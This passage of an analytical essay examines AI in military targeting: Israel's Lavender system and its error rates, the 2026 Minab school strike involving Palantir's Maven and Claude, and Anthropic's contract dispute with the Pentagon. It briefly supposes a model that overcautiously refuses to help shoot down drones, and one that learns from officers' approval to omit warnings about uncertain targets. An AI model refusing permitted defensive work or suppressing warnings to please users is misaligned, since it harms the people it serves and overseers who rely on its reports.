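The Guardian's early coverage of Lavender adds little independent support, because +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted. The New York Times did its own interviews and reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. UN figures also fit the account of strikes on homes, though they don't show which software,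 if any, had picked the houses. In the first month of the war, 6,120 of the dead, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families.

The limits on civilian deaths and the attacks on homes therefore have some outside support, but the 20-second and 10 per cent figures come only from the officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems, but concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

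A 2026 documentary, *NAZA*, added testimony from 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham directed it with Rachel Szor, so it isn't independent of his earlier reporting. In an article also titled *NAZA* (2026), in the Bolivian newspaper Los Tiempos, the directors write that the film is about orders and policies rather than departures from them, and that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. They conclude that Israel deliberately killed civilians on a mass scale, which Israel denies.

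The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for omitting verification and not asking the military to respond. The film's most striking allegation, that the army planned a strike expecting 500 civilian deaths, comes from one interviewee, and a military source flatly denied it to JNS. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its team had used leaked classified documents and interviewed more than 100 sources, according to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*. That is a reason to take the testimony about general policy seriously, but it doesn't provide a second source for the claim about the planned strike.

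### How the threshold changes the errors

B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. To illustrate the possible effect with invented figures, suppose a system scores 600,000 men, of whom 30,000 are militants. At a high threshold, it marks 60 per cent of the militants and 0.35 per cent of the others. Lowering the threshold raises those shares to 80 per cent and 2 per cent.

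| | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Militants marked | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| Others marked | about 2,000 | 11,400 |
| Share of marked men who are not militants | 10 per cent | 32 per cent |

The lower threshold adds 6,000 militants to the list and about 9,400 other men, so roughly three in five of the additions are mistakes. The general formula is

share wrongly marked = (*f* × *C*) / (*t* × *M* + *f* × *C*)

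where *M* is the number of militants, *C* the number of other men, *t* the share of militants above the threshold and *f* the share of other men above it. Because *C* is so much larger than *M*, a small rise in *f* adds thousands of people.

Applying the reported 10 per cent error rate to the reported 37,000 people gives 3,700 wrongly marked. That may be too low. According to B., 37,000 was the peak, and the number kept changing with the threshold. If the staff measured the error rate at a stricter threshold, it does not apply to the longer list. And if they checked 300 names and found 30 errors, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

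### What people decided

Someone had to choose the threshold, the length of the review, the civilian limit and the place of attack, because none of these was part of the trained model.

A second invented example compares their effects. Suppose an air force bombs 1,000 homes to kill 1,000 marked men, 100 of whom are not militants, and each bomb also kills five relatives. The bombing kills 5,100 civilians. With a perfect list, the air force would not have bombed the 100 wrong homes, and it would have killed 4,500 civilians. If it had used the perfect list to find and bomb another 100 militants at home, it would have killed 5,000. If it had attacked the original 1,000 men when they were away from other people, it would have killed only the 100 civilians among them.

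In practice, the army would have found fewer of these men away from home. The officers said the army bombed homes partly because surveillance data made it easy to link each man to a house. Still, the example shows that an accurate list does little to protect the families of men who belong on it.

Armies can set these limits very differently. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said the permitted number of civilian deaths was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. In Gaza, B. said, the limit for a junior militant fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. With the limit at five, officers often could not bomb a house if the whole family was home, even though the software had not changed.

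Junior officers made some of the decisions. One source said that when the pace of attacks slowed, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, and later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

Israel's leaders also pressed the army to strike more. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The military chief said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why it had not struck 5,000. When told that the army had no more approved targets, he said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 2014 war. Ben Daniel argues that the leaders intended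 the destruction, and that AI made it possible and made each strike appear to be a separate, lawful decision.

He goes too far in claiming that destruction on this scale was impossible without AI. Air forces flattened cities in the 1940s, and a leader who doesn't care what gets hit doesn't need software to pick targets. The argument is more convincing for the bombing of thousands of individual men in their homes, because officers working by hand could not have found so many so quickly.

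Some officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought it was more ethical to bomb Lavender's junior targets than to bomb evacuated tower blocks for deterrence, as the army had done. Both may be right that the alternatives were worse, but B. compared the machine with a grieving soldier working alone, and a slower review by several people was also possible.

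### The companies that supplied the computing

American companies sold the Israeli military storage and AI for intelligence work, though nobody has shown publicly that Lavender itself ran on a commercial cloud. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen to nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. Officers used the technology to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which they could then check against Israel's own targeting systems.

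Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. That August, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that officers had used them to prepare air strikes. In September, Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services that the unit used, citing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

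This is an identifiable human decision, but it may not have changed much. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon. Amazon and Google also share a cloud contract with the Israeli government, signed in 2021 and worth about $1.2 billion. The newspaper reported in October 2025 that the contract bars them from cutting off government users who break the companies' own rules. If that is correct, the two companies gave up much of their power to refuse service before the war began.

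Other suppliers had already loosened their rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. A supplier's refusal matters most when the buyer can't easily replace the product, and storage and translation are easy to replace.

### Whether the score measured the wrong thing

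A defender of the misalignment account can reply that Lavender was never aligned. The officers wanted to find members of an armed wing, but the software found people whose data resembled that of people already on a list, much as the truck-finder found whatever usually stood beside a launcher.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training examples of militants included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. A system trained on them would tend to pick out other people with civilian patterns of communication. The officers said Lavender wrongly marked police, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people with second-hand phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military, taken together, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, though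 the organisation did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

War can make such a proxy less accurate. People who flee bombing change address and lose or share phones, so if Lavender used the features the 2021 book recommends, displacement would have raised civilians' scores. An error rate measured two weeks into the war might have been out of date a month later.

The training data are a further problem because an army has a list of people it believes are militants, but usually no comparable list of confirmed civilians. Engineers can train a model by comparing the people on the list with everyone else, an approach called positive-unlabelled learning, but "everyone else" includes militants whom the army has not identified. When the model gives a high score to someone who isn't on the list, they can't tell whether he is a militant or a civilian until someone investigates him. Taylor Kate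 Woodcock and Rainer Rehak analysed Lavender and concluded that it violates humanitarian law. They discuss their analysis in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org.

According to Abraham, the army's own check found that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas. Affiliation is broader than membership of the armed wing, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians. If the staff counted police officers as correct results, Lavender could have passed the check while marking many people whom the law protects.

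The reply therefore explains some of the wrongful marking, and perhaps more than the 10 per cent suggests. It applies less well to the decision to use the system. The truck-finder is dangerous because nobody knows what it has learned, whereas Lavender's users knew that it made mistakes. B. said that when they lowered the threshold, they saw it mark civil defence workers and police. They also had no settled definition of the people they wanted it to find, and engineers can't align a classifier with a category that its users keep widening. One source asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, counted as an operative.

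Longer reviews would have helped even with the same flawed score. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The officer checking the target listened only for a man's voice, so he could not tell if it was the wrong man.

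## The strike on the school in Minab

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, and US intelligence still listed the building as part of the base. Unlike Lavender's users, who knew that some of the men it marked were not militants, the planners at Minab apparently did not know they had chosen a school, and their software passed on a mistake that people had made years earlier.

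The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what is public about the causes comes from officials who took part in it and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Bloomberg published their account in September, and the Los Angeles Times carried it as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials said that small failures had accumulated and that someone could have caught any of them.

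The death toll is still uncertain. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of whom were six years old. Iran's ambassador to the UN had earlier said at least 175 people had died (*Old intelligence and AI?*, The Independent, 2026). In March, before the UN made its own count, an Iranian-American journalist objected that all the figures came from the regime (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, Fox News).

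### An outdated record

Just Security, drawing on New York Times reporting and satellite images, says the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. It describes a new fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The watchtowers were gone. The school had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers who worked next door, and others came from local families, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officers' children are civilians, so their attendance did not affect the school's protection under humanitarian law.

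In February 2026 the building was still labelled as military in the target coding that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied to US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. At least one intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and logged remarks about them, but the analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used for targeting.

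Militaries made this kind of mistake long before they had AI. In 1991 the US Air Force destroyed a public shelter in Baghdad that it believed was an Iraqi command post, according to Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and US databases still listed the embassy at its former site. An intelligence officer had doubted the target, but the strike went ahead.

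### What Maven does

The files on the school and other potential targets went into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. Palantir built Maven, and Air Force Times puts the contract at $1.3 billion. The system combines more than 150 kinds of input, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and shows the result in a single program. It can classify and rank targets, recommend weapons and assemble a strike plan. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officers can click and drag through work that used to take hours or days.

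Maven is therefore a decision-support system that advises and recommends, using both image models and language models. Anthropic's Claude scanned documents and summarised the relevant ones. It was in Maven even while Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly over its use. Albergotti wrote in March that language models were far from being able to make targeting decisions, though Palantir expected to give them more of the planning.

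A language model that accurately summarises an outdated file will repeat the error in it. If the summary leaves out the date of the last inspection, it may look more reliable than the file. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude handled any document about the school, so this is only one way such a model could have contributed.

The Americans hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, and Israel had carried out over 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing the Washington Post. A Russian news site, citing The Atlantic, puts the American total for the first weeks at 13,000 targets. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, found that the first days of the war involved far more targets than any recent American or Israeli campaign. It cautioned that the number of targets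 can't by itself predict the rate of civilian harm, as quoted in The Intercept (2026).

It is hard to say how much of this pace depended on AI. The United States had spent decades compiling its list of Iranian targets, and targeting a fixed site like the base depends less on image models than targeting a moving launcher. But officials in the investigation said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, including checking that each target served the operation's aims.

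### The days before the strike

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the Minab site, which was on file as a Guard facility.

Former military officials told Albergotti that people normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, these reviewers can ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for the Minab strike. A reviewer who saw only a recent picture of the building, labeled as military, might not have noticed that anything had changed.

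The Pentagon had recently employed specialists in this kind of problem. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. The teams mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, estimated who would be there and worked out ways to attack that were less dangerous to civilians. Bryant, a former targeting specialist and senior adviser in the programme, told ProPublica that he had thought the military was finally getting serious about the problem.

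Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that he had reduced several of them by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 staff in all, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. None of the remaining specialists reviewed the school. The officials attributed this partly to the lack of staff and partly to a separate decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory.

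A review would have had a good chance of saving the school, because the specialists' job included finding out which civilians were near a target, and the school had a website. The officials did not claim that a review would certainly have saved it.

Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though the officials could not say why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but military users often come to rely on such tools in ways the contracts don't describe. If so, each side may have thought the other was checking the data.

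### Conflicting accounts of the blame

Within two weeks of the strike, several incompatible explanations were in circulation, and later reporting added more.

| Account | Who gave it | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, perhaps Claude, chose the school | Critics, early March | Maven suggested and ranked targets, and Claude was part of it | Whether Claude had anything to do with this target |
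| People were to blame, not AI | Former officials and others familiar with the campaign, March | Analysts had failed to correct the record | Why the software did not catch the mistake |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Officials in the Pentagon investigation, September | Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | How much this mattered beside the other failures |
| The software was not at fault | Palantir, September | The company says it isn't responsible for the underlying data | What its users had been led to expect |

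The first account spread quickly because journalists had just reported that the military used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the same weeks, Salvaggio wrote his essay against relying on AI companies for restraint. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress also asked Hegseth how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that people make the final decisions, which would still be true if they approved whatever appeared on the list.

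The other three accounts contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, and they can all be true at once. Analysts left the record uncorrected, staff relied on software to find such mistakes, and the software may have met every requirement in its contract.

The accounts disagree about whether better use of AI would have helped. Albergotti argued that AI was unlikely to make this error because it can take in much more information than people can, and that a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. That argument is less reassuring given Bloomberg's account, in which the military already had an AI-enabled system with satellite images among its inputs and the target was still approved. AI's ability to find such errors matters less than whether people use it to check for them.

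Albergotti also compared military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though each accident attracts more attention. No public figures allow the same comparison for air strikes. He acknowledges that the number of strikes matters too. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but let an air force carry out three times as many strikes, mistaken strikes would rise by half.

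The missiles that struck the school in Minab went where people had sent them, so the danger lay in the planning. A treaty on autonomous weapons of the kind under discussion in Geneva would not have covered the strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), however, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

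### The UN finding and the American response

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab strike. Centcom denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

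The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission also concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door.

The investigators' central finding was that the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target went beyond negligence, because the United States had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This is a claim of recklessness, not of intent to hit a school.

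The UN mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reported. The Pentagon officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not mention this intelligence. Both accounts could be true, since planners may have had both an outdated file and a recent report. But if there was a recent report, somebody had looked at this site shortly before the attack, which would make it harder to explain the strike as one bad entry in a list of a thousand.

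The White House replied that the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as quoted by Gulf News, addressed the evidence about the building. The report isn't legally binding, though prosecutors could use its findings in later cases.

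US officials had been slow to acknowledge even that the missiles were American. In early March, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Trump suggested that Iran had done it. In May, Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. In June, Trump said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. By July, he was saying that nobody would ever be able to establish what had happened.

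### The unreleased report

Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside Centcom. In July, *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a CNN report, said the Pentagon had gone months without starting the last phase. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said the work had been nearly complete for several months. Both accounts could be right if investigators finished most of the work and their superiors then delayed the rest.

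In October Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Atlantic reported in November that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published anything by early December.

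Congress has tried to force publication through the annual defence bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The department can easily delay that deadline by keeping the investigation open, and it still describes the investigation as ongoing. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Senate version would restrict Hegseth's travel expenses until the department releases certain information. The bill was in final negotiations in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

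The delay matters for accountability, and it also leaves outsiders unable to say how far the software contributed. They would need to know what Maven displayed about the school, whether it had access to the newer pictures, and how long anyone spent on the file, all of which the investigators could presumably establish.

### Whether a better-aligned system would have spared the school

Maven was designed to gather the military's information about possible targets and help officers plan strikes. If it worked exactly as intended, even perfect alignment would not have kept the school off the target list, because the database listed the site as a Guard facility and the commanders wanted to destroy Guard facilities.

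A system built to refuse unlawful orders would not have helped either. Such a system has to assess whether an order is lawful from the information it has, and an attack on a naval headquarters is normally lawful in war. To refuse, it would have needed the information that the building was a school, which would also have stopped the officers.

A defender of the misalignment account can reply that this takes too narrow a view of what the users intended. The commanders wanted to hit the Guard, not whatever the database called a Guard facility. A system that acted on that intention would have treated the label as possibly out of date, checked the newer pictures, and warned someone about the playground. The case resembles the earlier example of the officer who orders a strike on an arms depot that has become a clinic.

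Palantir's later changes to Maven give this reply some support. According to a person familiar with the work, the company added features after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. No outsider has tested this claim, and the person did not say how many anomalies there were or how serious they were. But it suggests that engineers could have built such a check before the war, so a system that flagged the problem is a realistic alternative.

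It is less clear that the missing check was a failure of alignment. Maven seems to have lacked a function, and there is no public evidence that it pursued the wrong objective. There would be evidence of misalignment if Maven had detected the new walls and still ranked the building highly because training had rewarded it for producing long target lists. Designers of future systems should take that possibility seriously, because officers in a hurry will tend to prefer software that doesn't interrupt them, and a model that learns from their approval could learn to leave out warnings about uncertain targets.

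The reply also depends on whose intentions count. Some Centcom staff wanted Maven to catch stale data, whereas Palantir says that finding faults in the intelligence was not its job. Moreover, even a system that understood the commanders perfectly could not have read the 2019 remarks unless someone had given it access.

Someone also has to act on the warnings. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites, and that a checking program flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. The program would produce 8 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. If each takes an hour to resolve, ten analysts could clear them in about six hours, while one analyst working ten hours a day would need nearly six days. Centcom had gone from ten civilian-harm specialists to one. These rates are invented, but any checker sensitive enough to find a converted school will raise some false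 alarms, and a commander who has promised 1,000 targets in a day has a reason to ignore the warnings.

### What people could have decided differently

Several identifiable people and offices could have prevented the strike with what they knew at the time. The intelligence agencies could have connected the system that held the analyst's remarks to the one that supplied targets. Centcom could have required a comparison of old and new images for every building on the list, or asked its remaining specialist to look at the sites nearest to civilians. Hegseth could have kept the teams. The administration could have accepted a smaller opening attack, though officers would say that this would have given Iran time to fire back missiles that would also have killed people.

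The human-choice account is strong here because most of these choices involved known trade-offs. Hegseth could have seen that fewer people would be checking for civilians without understanding neural networks. Comparing old and new images would probably have been the easiest remedy, since the military already had the software to do it.

But the harm at Minab came from ordinary error, not from an obedient machine giving people what they wanted. Unlike the murderous commander, the planners would presumably have removed the school from the target list if they had known what it was. Former officials told Albergotti that sites are removed once someone identifies them as schools. The two accounts tend to neglect such error, but the older kind of safety engineering that Khlaaf and Myers West discuss was meant to control it. An engineer in that tradition would have asked how often the database was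 wrong and how many wrong entries the review caught. If one record in a thousand were as wrong as the one for Minab, 13,000 targets would include 13 such sites.

Palantir now emphasises civilian protection when it promotes its targeting software, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The new checks in Maven may well save lives, but they also give officers more reason to make the assumption that some of Centcom's staff wrongly made in February. In the invented example above, the program gives no warning for two of the ten civilian sites, and a reviewer who trusts it will be less inclined to check them again.

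## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over Claude

On 27 February 2026, the day before the strike on Minab, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Two courts have since reached different results on the government's response. The dispute also raises the question of whose intentions a model should follow when its developer and its user disagree, which the narrow definition of alignment leaves open.

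### The contract and the demand for all lawful uses

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were good at first. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version made for national security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

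Anthropic limits the use of its models in three ways, according to the undisputed facts set out by Judge Rita Lin in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company trains its models to follow human values and intentions. It runs monitoring software that can sometimes intervene when someone uses the commercial version harmfully. Customers also agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the software can't block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

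Anthropic's policy for defence work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause that would let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft wording by email for the next three months.

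On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. In his AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy also says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

The strategy doesn't define "alignment." The word could mean obedience to the operator, in which case Hegseth was accepting the same risk that his department cited two months later as a reason to exclude Claude. The rest of the dispute better fits a second reading, in which alignment means conforming to a developer's values and Hegseth was declining to wait for companies like Anthropic.

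### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake might cause. He said the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not trying to second-guess the military.

Anthropic would have to drop this kind of argument, or find another, if a later model made fewer lethal mistakes than the soldiers it replaced. The argument can also be tested, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that its own policy, Directive 3000.09, already requires tests, and usually senior approval, before anyone fields an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's best answer is that a developer may know about failures that a buyer's tests would miss.

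This restriction probably did the military little immediate harm, because attack drones don't need a large language model to steer themselves. Such a model would be more useful for coordinating many drones at once, but no army is known to have relied on one for this.

The objection to surveillance was mainly political. Amodei argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can buy some location data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. People have had some protection because no agency had enough staff to combine everyone's movements, purchases and online posts into files. A language model could do this for millions of people, possibly without breaking any law.

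Anthropic also objected on the technical ground that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the political objection would remain even if Claude made no mistakes, and it would be stronger with a more capable model.

The two restrictions therefore belong to different sides of the argument about where the danger lies. Better engineering could eventually remove the reason for the first, but it would make the second, on surveillance, more pressing, because the danger there is a system that does exactly what officials ask. Only a decision not to build or use such a system would help.

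Neither restriction applied to most of the military's uses of Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran campaign after the ban. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Someone who thinks the main danger lies in human choices could reasonably ask why the company ruled out a machine that fires without a person but not one that helps officers work through a thousand targets in a day.

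### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon first argued that Amodei had no authority to decide, because voters elect the president and Congress, which makes the law, and nobody elected him. If every supplier could add its own conditions, officers would have to work out which company's rules applied to which tool, and some of those companies would have worse motives than Anthropic. For example, a supplier with large investments in China might refuse to let its software help defend Taiwan. Anthropic conceded much of this when it said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

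But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive branch is usually the first to decide whether its own conduct is lawful, often in secret, and courts rarely review military operations. Some of the relevant limits are policies that the Pentagon can rewrite. A company that declines to sell something for a particular purpose does not overrule anyone if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

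The second argument was that commanders need to know their software will work. In a court declaration, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but the offer would have sounded like a demand for a veto to an officer imagining a missile attack.

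Suppose a warship's crew uses a language model to help coordinate its defences, and the developer has trained the model to refuse to take part in autonomous killing. Twenty drones approach the ship. Shooting them down would kill nobody, but the request resembles those the model learned to refuse, so it declines or stops to ask a question, and one of the drones hits the ship. The model learned what to refuse from examples, so neither the developer nor the navy can say exactly which requests it will refuse. Like the truck-finder, it may have learned to react to something that merely accompanied the forbidden requests in training.

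This argument is strong for a restriction that the developer has trained into the model but much weaker for one that exists only in a contract, because a clause cannot make software stop working during a battle. Much of the litigation was about which kind Anthropic's restrictions were.

### From the Venezuela operation to the designation

In early 2026 the Pentagon learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned, to another software vendor, the use of the company's technology in a military operation. The order in California doesn't name the operation. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, Anthropic put press reports into the court record that identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Defence officials then began to ask whether they could depend on Claude during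 operations.

There is little evidence for that worry. The administrative record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the operation was illegal or meant something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

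Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump announced the government-wide ban, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He added that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

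Anthropic expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full ban stood. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company about the risks of associating with it. The government did not treat the company consistently. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was releasing to selected users for cyber defence, and the National Security Agency was reportedly among the agencies that began using it.

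### The agreements with other laboratories

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. As OpenAI described it, the agreement lets the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but excludes mass domestic surveillance and keeps people responsible for the use of force. These terms seem close to what Anthropic had asked for, but OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, while Anthropic's would have applied whatever the policy said. That policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve every shot, and the Pentagon can revise it.

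OpenAI also said that it would run the models through the cloud and keep control of its own safety software. If it does, it may be more able in practice to interrupt a military user than Anthropic was with Claude Gov, which the Pentagon or its contractors ran without Anthropic's involvement. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement while accusing Anthropic of wanting a veto, which suggests that it objected more to a company claiming the authority to set limits than to a company having the technical means to impose them.

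In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater". He had just lost a large customer to a rival, so he was not neutral, but his point about the wording is fair, because a promise to obey existing law and policy adds little to what they already require.

The January strategy requires the lawful-use clause, so any other laboratory that has signed a contract under it has presumably accepted the clause too. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

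### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

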